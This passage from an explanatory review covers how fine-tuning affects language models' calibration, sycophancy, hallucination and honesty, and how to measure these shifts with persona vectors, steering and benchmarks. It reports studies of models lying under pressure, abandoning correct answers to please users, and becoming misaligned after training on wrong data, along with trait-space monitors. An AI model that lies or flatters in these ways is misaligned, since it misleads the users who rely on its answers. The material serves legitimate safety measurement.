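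There is some evidence that fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar facts can make its confidence match its accuracy less well. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B facts about 200 invented authors. Ordinary SFT lowered the model's TruthfulQA score by 13.9 points. Their method, FINCH, lowered it by 2.6 points, with almost the same accuracy on the new facts. FINCH sets the learning rate in inverse proportion to the square root of the current loss, so the model takes smaller steps while the material is unfamiliar. It also preserved calibration better than ordinary SFT, which implies that ordinary SFT had damaged it.

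The two lines of research therefore don't conflict directly, but they favor different choices of training data. Examples the model doesn't already know may keep its confidence modest early in training, but they put its existing knowledge at risk if training continues. Stopping early helps limit both overconfidence and knowledge loss.

### A confidence score may rank answers differently after training

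Many developers care mainly about how well confidence scores rank outputs, because they want to know which ones to check. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested how SFT affects this ranking. It covered 12 scores based on token probabilities or agreement, six models of up to 14 billion parameters, and three tasks (translation, question answering and maths), for a total of 216 combinations.

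The study uses the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which rejects the least confident outputs first and tracks the average quality of the rest. If $A$ is the area under the resulting curve,

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{confidence}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

A PRR of 1 means the score ranks outputs perfectly by quality, 0 means it does no better than chance, and a negative value means it does worse.

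After SFT, PRR fell in 112 combinations (43 of them statistically significant) and rose in 104 (47 significant). The paper concludes that fine-tuning is about as likely to improve calibration as to harm it. However, its scores don't all run in the same direction. High token probability means high confidence, but high entropy (a wide spread of probability over possible tokens) means low confidence. For BART, a small older model, PRR on question answering rose by 0.626 with token probability and fell by 0.638 with entropy. Both changes mean the ranking improved, but the totals appear to count the second as damage. Mixing the two kinds of score would produce a nearly even split whatever fine-tuning did.

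Average token probability ranked outputs better after SFT in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task. Four of the five declines were in maths, where PRR fell by 0.26 to 0.47. Comparisons with the untuned models are hard to interpret because some of those models were not yet attempting the task. Between the first and last epochs, only two of all 216 combinations showed a significant decline.

Even so, the scores were unstable. PRR fell by as much as 0.290 from one epoch to the next. If that fall was in one of the reversed scores, the ranking improved. The number of training examples (100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000) made a significant difference in 31 of the 216 combinations. Larger datasets also mean more training steps, but 13 significant differences remained when every model trained for 2,500 steps.

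The best confidence score can change during fine-tuning too. In the first epochs of training Qwen2.5-14B to translate into Afrikaans, the best of several scores was the ratio between the probabilities of its top candidate translation and a lower-ranked one. Later, the total probability of the top candidates worked better. A developer who chose a score before fine-tuning or after one epoch could therefore end up with one that is no longer the best.

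In a separate test on TruthfulQA, token probability separated Qwen2.5-14B's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.69 before fine-tuning and 0.55 afterwards. At 0.55, a threshold based on token probability would have been little better than choosing at random. The AUROC rose in four of the other five models, though it never went above 0.64.

Part of the cause is that token probability also reflects how familiar an output looks. SFT raised this probability for most outputs, whether or not they had improved. On two of the tasks, outputs that resembled the training data also tended to get slightly higher confidence. The retailer's model could therefore be most confident in the replies that sound most like the retailer's staff.

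### Recalibrating the model

The simplest remedy is temperature scaling. After fine-tuning, the developer divides the model's scores $z$ by a temperature $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(z/T)$$

A $T$ above 1 makes the model less confident without changing which answer it ranks first, so accuracy stays the same. The developer chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest loss on held-out questions.

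Other remedies change the training. Label smoothing gives a small part of the target probability to the wrong tokens, so a confidence of 1 no longer minimizes the loss. Huang and colleagues found that this reduced calibration error with almost no drop in accuracy, although it helped Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters much less than one with 8 billion.

CogCalib, a method by Wang, Shi and colleagues, applies such a penalty only to familiar examples. It treats an example as familiar when its current loss is below a threshold, and updates the threshold as the model learns. Penalising every example lowered accuracy, because the model also learned less from the unfamiliar ones. The table shows Llama3-8B's ECE on new questions from each of five multiple-choice datasets, after fine-tuning on that dataset.

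| Method | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge | Winogrande (small) | Winogrande (medium) | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 0.112 | 0.165 | 0.205 | 0.148 | 0.095 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.099 | 0.123 | 0.154 | 0.115 | 0.077 |
| Average of three fine-tuned models | 0.060 | 0.131 | 0.148 | 0.101 | 0.067 |
| CogCalib with label smoothing | 0.025 | 0.048 | 0.089 | 0.041 | 0.020 |

CogCalib's accuracy was equal to that of ordinary SFT or up to 2 points higher. Its calibration lead over temperature scaling may be partly due to a weak baseline, since temperature scaling helped surprisingly little here. A single temperature can usually bring average confidence close to average accuracy on similar questions.

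More seriously, temperature scaling can make calibration worse when the questions change. After fine-tuning on open-ended medical questions, Llama3-8B had an ECE of 0.069 on ARC-Challenge. Applying the temperature fitted to the medical questions raised this to 0.586. The model was right 74% of the time, so even complete certainty would have given an ECE of only 0.26. The temperature must therefore have made it far too unsure. This was a harsh test, because the temperature was fitted to long answers and the new task needed single letters. When the subject changed less, temperature scaling still helped slightly. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) also notes that a fitted temperature transfers poorly between datasets, and proposes learning it together with the model's weights.

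CogCalib stayed better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.028 in the same test. Bayesian-LoRA also works during training, by learning a distribution over the added matrices instead of one fixed version. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports ECE reductions of up to 84% in models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, using about 1.2 times the training resources of ordinary LoRA.

It makes sense for the retailer to start by having staff mark a few hundred held-out replies as right or wrong after each training run. It could then compare several scores and set a new threshold for the best one. If returns and deliveries need different thresholds, a single temperature won't be enough.

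### Stated percentages and larger models

A model's stated confidence is often a poor guide to its accuracy even before downstream fine-tuning. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), six of seven small chat models gave a confidence of at least 95% on more than 87% of questions. Scores this similar are barely useful for ranking answers by how likely they are to be correct.

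*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base models with their chat versions on MMLU. In the table, the number before each arrow is the base model's ECE, and the number after it is the chat model's ECE in its normal chat format.

| Model | Token probability | Stated percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 → 0.17 | 0.35 → 0.51 |
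| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 → 0.11 | 0.17 → 0.41 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 → 0.24 | 0.45 → 0.65 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 → 0.14 | 0.40 → 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 → 0.25 | 0.52 → 0.68 |

The larger chat model in each family had better calibrated token probabilities, but size had a less consistent effect on the calibration of stated percentages. The figures in the second column are worse than they would be in normal use, because the researchers asked each model about all four options, including the three wrong ones. A model that answered "95%" every time would have an ECE of 0.70 on this test.

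The chat models were also more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own than when it came from a user. The average difference was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked. GPT-5.2, a larger commercial model, showed a difference of 8 to 22 points. Moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking for its confidence as a percentage reduces the overconfidence without any training, but the researchers did not test this on models that a customer had fine-tuned.

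Training can directly improve a model's stated confidence, but ECE may fall while that confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones poorly. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning with the reward $z - (c - z)^2$, where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. The ECE fell, but the AUROC did not improve. Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model produces, and before this training fewer than 5% of its responses stated a confidence below 0.5.

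Their remedy is a round of SFT beforehand. The original model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 60% of the answers are right, the target is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. Training uses equal numbers of responses for each target value. The model trains on the stated confidence in every response but on the reasoning only in right ones, so it doesn't learn to imitate its mistakes. Across 16 benchmarks and five reinforcement-learning methods, this improved both calibration and ranking, while accuracy stayed similar.

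## Can the shifts be foreseen from the training data?

A developer can run the tests described so far only after training the model. A forecast from the data would come earlier, when examples are still easy to rewrite or remove. The similarity between new names and old ones already gives a rough forecast of forgetting. For traits such as sycophancy, the best-known method comes from Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025).

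### A direction for each trait

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait. Anthropic's researchers worked mainly with three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) in two finished chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They find the direction as follows:

1. Write instructions that call for the trait, such as agreeing with the user whatever the facts, and instructions that call for the opposite.
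2. Have the model answer questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. Average the activations at one layer over each set of answers.
4. Subtract one average from the other:

$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{with trait}} - \bar{a}_{\text{without trait}}$$

Steering, which means adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations while the model writes, tests whether the direction affects behaviour. Adding the sycophancy vector caused the models to flatter users, and the hallucination vector caused them to invent information.

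Developers can use the same direction, $v$, to track how fine-tuning shifts a model. They average the model's activations on a fixed set of prompts before and after training, then measure how far the average has moved along $v$. In Anthropic's experiments, this distance correlated strongly with how much of the trait the fine-tuned model showed.

### Comparing the data with the model's own answers

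That measurement still requires a trained model. The projection difference needs only the original model and the data. For each prompt $x_i$, it compares the training response $y_i$ with the response $y'_i$ that the original model writes by itself:

$$\text{projection difference} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat{v}\cdot\big[a(x_i, y_i) - a(x_i, y'_i)\big]$$

Here $a$ is the average activation over a response, and $\hat{v}$ is $v$ scaled to length 1.

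Suppose activations had two coordinates instead of several thousand. The average is (4, 3) for sycophantic answers and (1, −1) for the others, so $v$ = (3, 4) and $\hat{v}$ = (0.6, 0.8). A customer wrongly complains that her parcel came late. The model's own reply has activations (4, 2), and the apology in the retailer's archive has (5, 5). The difference is (1, 3), and its projection is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3, so training on the apology should make the model more sycophantic. A reply at (8, −1) is further from the model's own, but the difference of (4, −3) has a projection of 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so training on it should change something other than sycophancy.

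Without the subtraction, a reply would also score high if the model already writes that way and has little to learn from it.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) derives the projection difference as a shortcut for influence functions. With one simplification, the influence of an example on a trait is $v^\top M\,\nabla_a\mathcal{L}$, where $\nabla_a\mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the activations and $M$ describes how a change made on the training prompt carries over to a test prompt. The shortcut omits $M$ and replaces the gradient with the gap between the two responses. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds with the shortcut, compared with 1,161 for influence functions.

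Leaving out $M$ should matter most when the training data is unlike the test, and the results fit this. Kowal and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in equal parts, deleted the highest-scoring ones and trained again. Leaving out $M$ worked well on bad medical advice and extreme opinions. On maths problems with mistaken solutions, it was less reliable than influence functions at finding the examples that made the model "evil".

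### Which datasets contained errors

Anthropic's researchers built their main datasets to induce bad traits. Even after training on one that consisted of maths problems with mistaken solutions, the models showed evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sport, with five grades of wrongness. For the models trained on maths, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% with the mildest errors to over 60% with the worst. The models' activations also moved towards dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism.

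Training on correct data shifted traits much less. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on correct medical answers, and none of Anthropic's three traits rose. In *Objective Matters* (2026), training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary maths problems shifted its scores for traits such as narcissism only modestly, and most of the shifts were within the margin of error.

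| Training data | Correct? | Effect on traits | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths with mistaken solutions | No | More evil, sycophancy and hallucination | Anthropic |
| Wrong answers on four subjects | No | More misaligned answers | Villegas-Suarez and colleagues |
| Medical answers | Yes | No rise | Chen and Arditi |
| Ordinary maths problems | Yes | Small shifts, mostly within the margin of error | *Objective Matters* |
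| 1,000 recent facts | Yes | More hallucination | Chen and Arditi |

The recent facts are the exception among the correct datasets. They dated from after the model's training data ended, and the model learned each one from 20 differently worded conversations. It then became more likely to make things up in general. This supports the idea that training on unfamiliar facts teaches a model a habit of guessing, although Chen and Arditi report no control fine-tune on familiar facts.

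The test closest to ordinary data used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. Anthropic's researchers fine-tuned models on the conversations with the highest projection difference for a trait, on those with the lowest, and on a random sample. Training on the high-scoring conversations produced more of the trait than training on the random sample, and the low-scoring ones usually produced less. The high-scoring conversations still had this effect after another model removed those that openly showed the trait. For example, answers to vague questions promoted hallucination. The retailer's archive could contain many such answers, because customers often write "where is it?" without an order number.

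This is good evidence that the scores can rank real conversations, but weaker evidence about a whole archive, which would probably be closer to the random sample than to either extreme.

Kowal and colleagues also tried filtering the Open Assistant conversations. Training a base model on all of them raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on the safest 5%, chosen by projection without the subtraction, gave a score of 0.8, and the model followed instructions equally well. The lower score may come partly from training on less data, since the score tended to rise with the amount of data.

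### What the scores can miss

Scores are hard to compare between datasets on different subjects. Within each of four subjects, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that the data's projection onto dishonesty rose with how wrong the answers were, with a median rank correlation of 0.80. But when they pooled all 20 datasets, the correlation between this projection and misalignment after training was only 0.05. Projection onto machiavellianism had a correlation of 0.78 with misalignment, but a developer wouldn't have known in advance to rely on that trait. The study didn't subtract the projection of the model's own responses, which might have removed some of the differences between subjects.

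A score may also distinguish false training data from true data without predicting how much harm the false data will do. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught a model false facts, such as Remain winning the UK's 2016 referendum, using two kinds of dataset. For the "instructed" data, they told the model that generated the answers to assert the falsehood and never admit it. For the "immersive" data, they described a world in which the falsehood was true. They deleted these instructions before training. The instructed data caused more misalignment for nearly all of the 12 facts, apparently because the trained model kept representing the truth while stating the opposite. Yet both kinds of data scored about equally far above true statements on hallucination and dishonesty.

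Only the sycophancy score separated the two kinds of data for all seven facts checked. The researchers suspect that the score reflected the compliant stance they had asked for. The privacy filter described earlier may likewise have picked up an emotional tone.

Harmless training can move a model's activations in the same direction as harmful training. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tracked four models along seven trait directions. In Llama and Gemma, training on correct maths and training on bad medical advice pushed the activations in almost the same overall direction, though the medical advice pushed them further. Distance alone didn't reliably predict misalignment either, since two Llama runs moved equally far along the main direction but one gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the other 29.2%. A monitor that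 used all seven directions missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints in datasets it had not been fitted to, and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the safe ones. It has to be calibrated on earlier runs with known outcomes, and it predicts misalignment rather than sycophancy or hallucination.

Filtering out individual examples fails when each contains only a trace of the trait. Suppose 75,000 examples have an average projection difference of 0.05, and individual differences vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1 for unrelated reasons. The standard error of the average is $1/\sqrt{75{,}000} \approx 0.0037$, so the average is about 14 standard errors above zero, which is a clear warning if nothing else has shifted it. But each example's score is almost entirely noise, so deleting the highest-scoring examples would remove little more of the trait than deleting examples at random.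 This may be part of why filtering Olmo 3's preference data failed.

Finally, someone has to name a trait before its shift can be predicted, and the side effects of training can be hard to guess. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, fine-tuned three models on 50 examples of one trait at a time and measured the effect on 24 traits. Training for virtue ethics made the models more spiteful, and training a model to claim sentience often made it seek more power.

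Fine-tuning other models for the same trait predicted such side effects best, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Prompting the model to show the trait, without training it, gave 0.58, and asking Claude Opus 5.5 for a prediction gave at most about 0.35. If the retailer uses a vendor's model whose activations it can't read, it could therefore fine-tune a small open model on the archive first and test that. The forecast might be less accurate than in this study, where every dataset strongly showed a single trait.

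### More than one direction for sycophancy

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) searched checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 for vectors representing four traits, including sycophancy but not hallucination. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, although humour took much longer. Vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished chat model. Post-training therefore seems to strengthen or weaken existing traits, and a small fine-tune could plausibly do the same without teaching the model anything new.

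The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to those from the end of pretraining, yet both could steer the model. So quite different directions can control what researchers call the same trait, and a dataset could score high on one and low on another.

Sycophancy also covers several behaviours. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) gave models claims such as 18 − 12 = 5, to which a model can respond by agreeing with the false claim, praising the user, or both. In the middle layers of Qwen3-30B, the activation direction for agreeing with false claims was almost unrelated to the one for agreeing with true claims, with a cosine similarity of about 0.07 at layer 25. Praise had a separate direction throughout. Steering along one of the three directions left the other two behaviours mostly unchanged.

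In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) trained probes on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's activations for five sycophancy datasets. The datasets fell into two groups. A probe trained on one dataset worked well on others in its group but poorly on the other group. Probes trained on projections onto persona directions, instead of the full activations, transferred better between the groups. The test sets had only 22 to 40 examples each, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

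Anthropic describes its sycophancy trait as insincere flattery, so a low score on that vector should not much reassure the retailer. Its staff may rarely flatter anyone but often agree that a parcel was late when it wasn't. To detect this, the retailer would need a vector built from examples of agreeing with false claims.

### Steering during training and afterwards

A persona vector can also counteract a shift. One way is to subtract it while the fine-tuned model generates text. In Anthropic's experiments, this reversed the unwanted traits but made the models less capable.

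Preventive steering instead adds the vector during training and removes it afterwards. In the two-dimensional example, the archived reply lies 3 units further along the sycophancy direction than the model's own reply. If the developer adds those 3 units during training, the weights don't have to change to produce them, and the model returns to its usual level of sycophancy afterwards. Anthropic reports little or no drop in MMLU scores.

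Chen and Arditi compared both methods on the 1,000 recent facts, using just enough steering to bring hallucination back to its original level.

| Method | Recent facts answered correctly | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No training | about 6% | – |
| Ordinary SFT | 93% | – |
| Steering afterwards | 37% | Substantially lower |
| Preventive steering | 79% | Preserved |

Preventive steering was clearly better, but it still lowered performance on what the training was meant to teach by 14 points. When the model was trained on the correct medical answers, preventive steering hardly affected its MMLU score and reduced sycophancy and hallucination to about zero, below their original levels.

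Tang, Murillo and colleagues (*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, 2026) had less success with preventive steering. They trained three models on data that raised sycophancy or hallucination to between 89% and 100%. Even with the strongest steering, hallucination stayed at 70% or above in every model. This may be because they steered at a single layer, while Chen and Arditi steered at all of them.

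MMLU scores hardly changed, but other behaviour did. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, steering for hallucination cut the success rate of harmful requests from 72.3% to 4.4%, a much larger change than in hallucination itself. In Llama, however, steering for sycophancy slightly raised that rate. Each result comes from a single run.

Steering against sycophancy can also make a model stubborn. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) tested whether steered models could resist unsupported pressure and still change an answer for good reason. They did both in only 5 of 36 settings, or 10 after the steering directions were adjusted. MMLU would not detect this problem, because its questions contain no user who objects. If the retailer steers its model, it should also test the model on chats in which a customer correctly disputes an answer.

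## How can a real shift be told from a change in format, capability or chance?

Suppose the retailer asks its model 500 questions in which a customer states something false. The error rate is 10% before fine-tuning and 14% afterwards. The model may have become more sycophantic, or it may have started writing answers that the scoring program misreads, become worse at the questions themselves, or scored four points worse by chance. The retailer can test for each of these explanations.

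### Format: can the test still read the answers?

A fine-tuned model may answer test questions in the format it learned during training. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four small chat models on several tasks, including science questions answered with a single letter. Some of the models then replied to harmful requests with a single letter too. Llama Guard 3, an automatic safety classifier, labelled many of these replies unsafe, although a single letter can hardly help anyone do harm. In the version of Qwen3-8B that did best on the science questions, the share of replies labelled unsafe rose from 6.8% to 35.8%, and at least part of that rise is a grading error.

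Reading twenty replies would reveal this problem. For larger sets of replies, Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under another language model. This catches incoherent replies but can miss fluent replies that answer the wrong question.

Some answers can't be scored at all, and researchers treat these in different ways. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) counts them as wrong, *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) leaves them out, and *ABCD* (2026) replaces them with a random option. Suppose the original model gives 100 readable answers, 80 of them right. The fine-tuned model gives 90 readable answers, 72 of them right, and 10 that the program can't read. With four options per question, the choice of rule decides whether there is a decline:

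| Unreadable answers | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 80% | 72% |
| Leave out | 80% | 80% |
| Replace with a random option | 80% | 74.5% |

The share of unreadable answers can be higher than ten in 100. In *ABCD*, the main extraction rule failed on about 20% to 30% of the answers from two DeepSeek models, mostly because of details such as missing spaces.

Researchers can score a model without reading its text by comparing the probabilities it gives to the permitted answers, such as A to D, but this can completely hide a change in format. The method always returns a score, even if the model would have written something else. For example, a customer support model that opens every reply with "Hi there" might give the four letters a combined probability of one in a million, and the program would still rank them.

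*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of this. Models were shown a multiple-choice question and asked how many of 100 readers would get it right. Qwen3-4B began by answering the question itself in 118 of 120 cases, and it gave the permitted forecasts a median total probability of about $10^{-15}$. Across three Qwen3 models, the forecasts had an AUC of 0.49, no better than chance. Starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the AUC to 0.62. The paper suggests checking the total probability of the permitted answers and treating a median below one half as a warning. A low median doesn't prove the scores are useless, because in another of the paper's tests, scores based on very improbable options still ranked answers usefully.

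Small changes in the prompt can also change bias scores. Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2024), in *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, gave 12 models the gender questions from BBQ in nine formats that differed only in the instruction and in whether the option letters were capitals. For the chat version of Llama-2-13B, the share of correct "unknown" answers varied by 20 percentage points and the ambiguous bias score by 7.9 points. By comparison, the average BBQ score changed by at most 4.1 points in the teacher-and-student experiment described earlier. Using the same prompt before and after fine-tuning removes some of this variation, but not if fine-tuning changes how the model responds to that prompt.

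Changes in answer length need a separate check. Suppose a model's answers shrink from ten claims, two of them false, to four claims, one of them false. The number of false claims per answer has halved, but the share of claims that are false has risen from 20% to 25%. Reporting both figures and the number of true claims avoids a misleading result in either direction.

### Graders that respond to tone

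When another language model grades the answers, a change in style can look like a change in substance. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), five models compared pairs of responses that had the same content, but one was in plain prose and the other had headings and bullet points. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the five models chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average.

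Tone can have a similar effect. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) describes graders that mistake polite or emotional wording for quality. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated job interviews with the same technical content in either a hedged or a confident tone. It credited the candidate with at least basic understanding in 2 of 11 hedged interviews and 7 of 11 confident ones. The sample is small, but it suggests that a fine-tuned model could seem more knowledgeable just by sounding more certain.

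High agreement between the grader and human raters doesn't rule this out. Suppose the original model and a warm version both get 10% of questions wrong, and the grader spots every wrong answer. It also mistakenly fails 2% of the original model's right answers and 6% of the warm model's. The measured error rates are then

$$10\% + 0.02 \times 90\% = 11.8\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 10\% + 0.06 \times 90\% = 15.4\%$$

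The grader is right on 96% of all answers, yet it has created a difference of 3.6 percentage points, nearly as large as the retailer's. Researchers therefore need to report its accuracy separately for each model.

### Capability: is the model dishonest or just wrong?

A model that has forgotten a store's return period will give customers the wrong one, and a test that counts false statements will make it look less honest. To separate honesty from accuracy, researchers have to find out what the model believes and compare its statements with that belief.

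Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, do this with about 1,500 examples. Each concerns a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has three steps:

1. Put the model under pressure to say something false about the claim. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), the six kinds of pressure include asking the model to continue a draft that contains falsehoods and to stand by a false statement it has already made.
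2. Ask about the claim neutrally three times. For yes-or-no claims, also ask two indirect questions. If the answers are inconsistent, record that the model has no belief.
3. Have another model convert every response into a definite value, such as "above 5%", and let a program compare the values.

The model lies if what it says under pressure contradicts its belief, and it is inaccurate if its belief is false. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

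Among the early-2025 models tested, the share of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. More knowledgeable models were therefore not more honest, which a test of factual accuracy alone could not have shown.

MASK's main honesty score can rise after fine-tuning even if the model lies about a larger share of the claims on which it has a belief, because the score counts a missing belief as "not a lie". Suppose the original model has consistent beliefs about 80 of 100 claims and lies about 32, which gives an honesty score of 68%. After fine-tuning, it has consistent beliefs about only 60 claims and lies about 27. Its score rises to 73%, but the share of its beliefs that it lies about also rises, from 40% to 45%. The fairest comparison uses only the claims on which both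 models have consistent beliefs. Researchers also need to test the fine-tuned model's beliefs again, because if they reuse the original model's beliefs, they will count forgotten facts as lies.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) establishes a model's beliefs by sampling five answers to each question when the model has no incentive to lie. It keeps only the questions the model answers correctly, so whenever the model later contradicts one of these answers, it has already shown that it can answer that question correctly.

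Neither method would catch an invented delivery date. The retailer's model has no belief about the parcel to contradict, so it isn't lying in this sense. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) uses a broader idea, epistemic honesty, which means claiming no more than one has grounds for. A confident guess fails that standard even if it turns out to be right. The retailer needs an abstention test to detect this kind of failure.

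### Gap, push and flip

The usual sycophancy rate depends on both how strongly a suggestion affects the model and how confident the model was in its answer beforehand. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions to separate the two.

Let $a$ be the model's own answer and $x$ the option that the user suggests. The gap is the lead of $a$ over $x$ in log-probability, and the push is the part of that lead that the suggestion removes:

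$$\text{gap} = \log p(a) - \log p(x), \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap}_{\text{before}} - \text{gap}_{\text{after}}$$

A flip occurs when $x$ becomes the model's answer, which requires a push at least as large as the original gap. Consider two models answering a question with two options:

| | Gap before | Push | Gap after | Probability of own answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 73% → 38% | Flips |
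| Model B | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 92% → 62% | Keeps its answer |

The suggestion had a larger effect on Model B, but Model B would rank as less sycophantic by flip rate. Since SFT tends to make models more confident, a fine-tuned model can flip less often without giving the user's opinion any less weight. Its greater confidence also makes it less likely to abandon a wrong answer when the user is right.

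Yao and colleagues measured this in 13 checkpoints from five open model families of 7 to 8 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. They sorted each model's correct answers into five groups by the gap between the answer and the runner-up, then compared models where the gaps were similar. Post-training made the typical gap two to twenty times as large, while accuracy on most question sets changed by only a few points.

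Every base model already shifted its answers toward a claim placed before the question, and shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from a stranger known for being wrong. Across ten such comparisons between suggestions, the same suggestion had the larger effect in the base model and its finished chat version in 196 of 200 cases. Post-training therefore changed the size of these effects more than their order. However, much of the shift came from the mention of an option rather than deference to its source, since a sentence that only mentions an option ("One of the listed options is B") had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement.

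The results were different when the user objected after the model had answered. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models the researchers could test mostly kept their answers, particularly the firm ones. Post-trained models gave up more than half of their loosely held right answers and, depending on the model, 6% to 52% of their firmest ones. Naming a wrong option had a stronger effect. In post-trained models, "I think the answer is X" flipped 61% to 100% of known answers when it came as a reply, compared with 12% to 52% when it came before the question.

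Studies disagree about where sycophancy comes from partly because they measured behaviours with different origins. Wei and colleagues put the user's opinion in the prompt and found that base models agreed with it. Blank and colleagues objected after the model answered and found that preference optimisation made Olmo 3 give in more. Yao and colleagues confirmed the earlier finding that DPO made Tülu 3 give in less.

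The rebuttal test by Yang and colleagues still doesn't fit, because all three base models abandoned right answers more often than their SFT versions. The test compared plain flip rates on open-ended answers, so smaller gaps in the base models could explain the result, but nobody has checked.

In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) studied 56 models with a nearly identical method and reached a similar conclusion about firmness. On matched questions, chat models flipped 16.3% of the time and base models 23.3%. The improvement came entirely from larger gaps, with no detectable increase in resistance to pressure. Below about 7 billion parameters, chat models were not reliably more robust than their base versions.

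De Marez and colleagues also note that pushes are hard to compare between models, because doubling all of a model's scores would double its gaps and its pushes without changing any of its answers. They therefore divide each push by the spread of the model's own gaps.

The warmth experiment leaves the same question open because it measured the added effect of users' false beliefs only in error rates. Warmth training may have strengthened the influence of those beliefs, or it may only have weakened the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones, so that the same influence changed more answers. The second explanation is plausible because errors also rose on plain questions.

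A model may also change its answer for reasons unrelated to the user's opinion. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, note that "Are you sure?" tests are hard to distinguish from ordinary robustness tests, and that none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic. A neutral second message helps separate sycophancy from general instability. Yao and colleagues use "Please give your final answer", and any answers that change after it show how unstable the model is without an objection.

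Yao and colleagues' method is also limited because it uses only the first letter of a multiple-choice answer, although in nearly every case that letter matched what the model went on to write at least 98.5% of the time. The gap also depends on format. Adding the chat template, the markers that separate the user's message from the reply, raised the typical gap for Mistral's chat model from between 5 and 8 to between 14 and 16. A developer who uses the template in only one of two tests could mistake the difference for an effect of fine-tuning.

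### Comparing models that do the task equally well

Two fine-tuned models can also differ because one learned more. In the experiments on new knowledge, for example, training only the attention layers protected old facts, but the model learned almost none of the new ones.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should therefore choose training settings by performance on the intended task and only then compare side effects. One of their comparisons concerns SafeLoRA, which adjusts the trained LoRA matrices to preserve a model's refusals. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on school maths:

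| Training | Maths accuracy | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, most accurate version | 68.5% | 6.9% |
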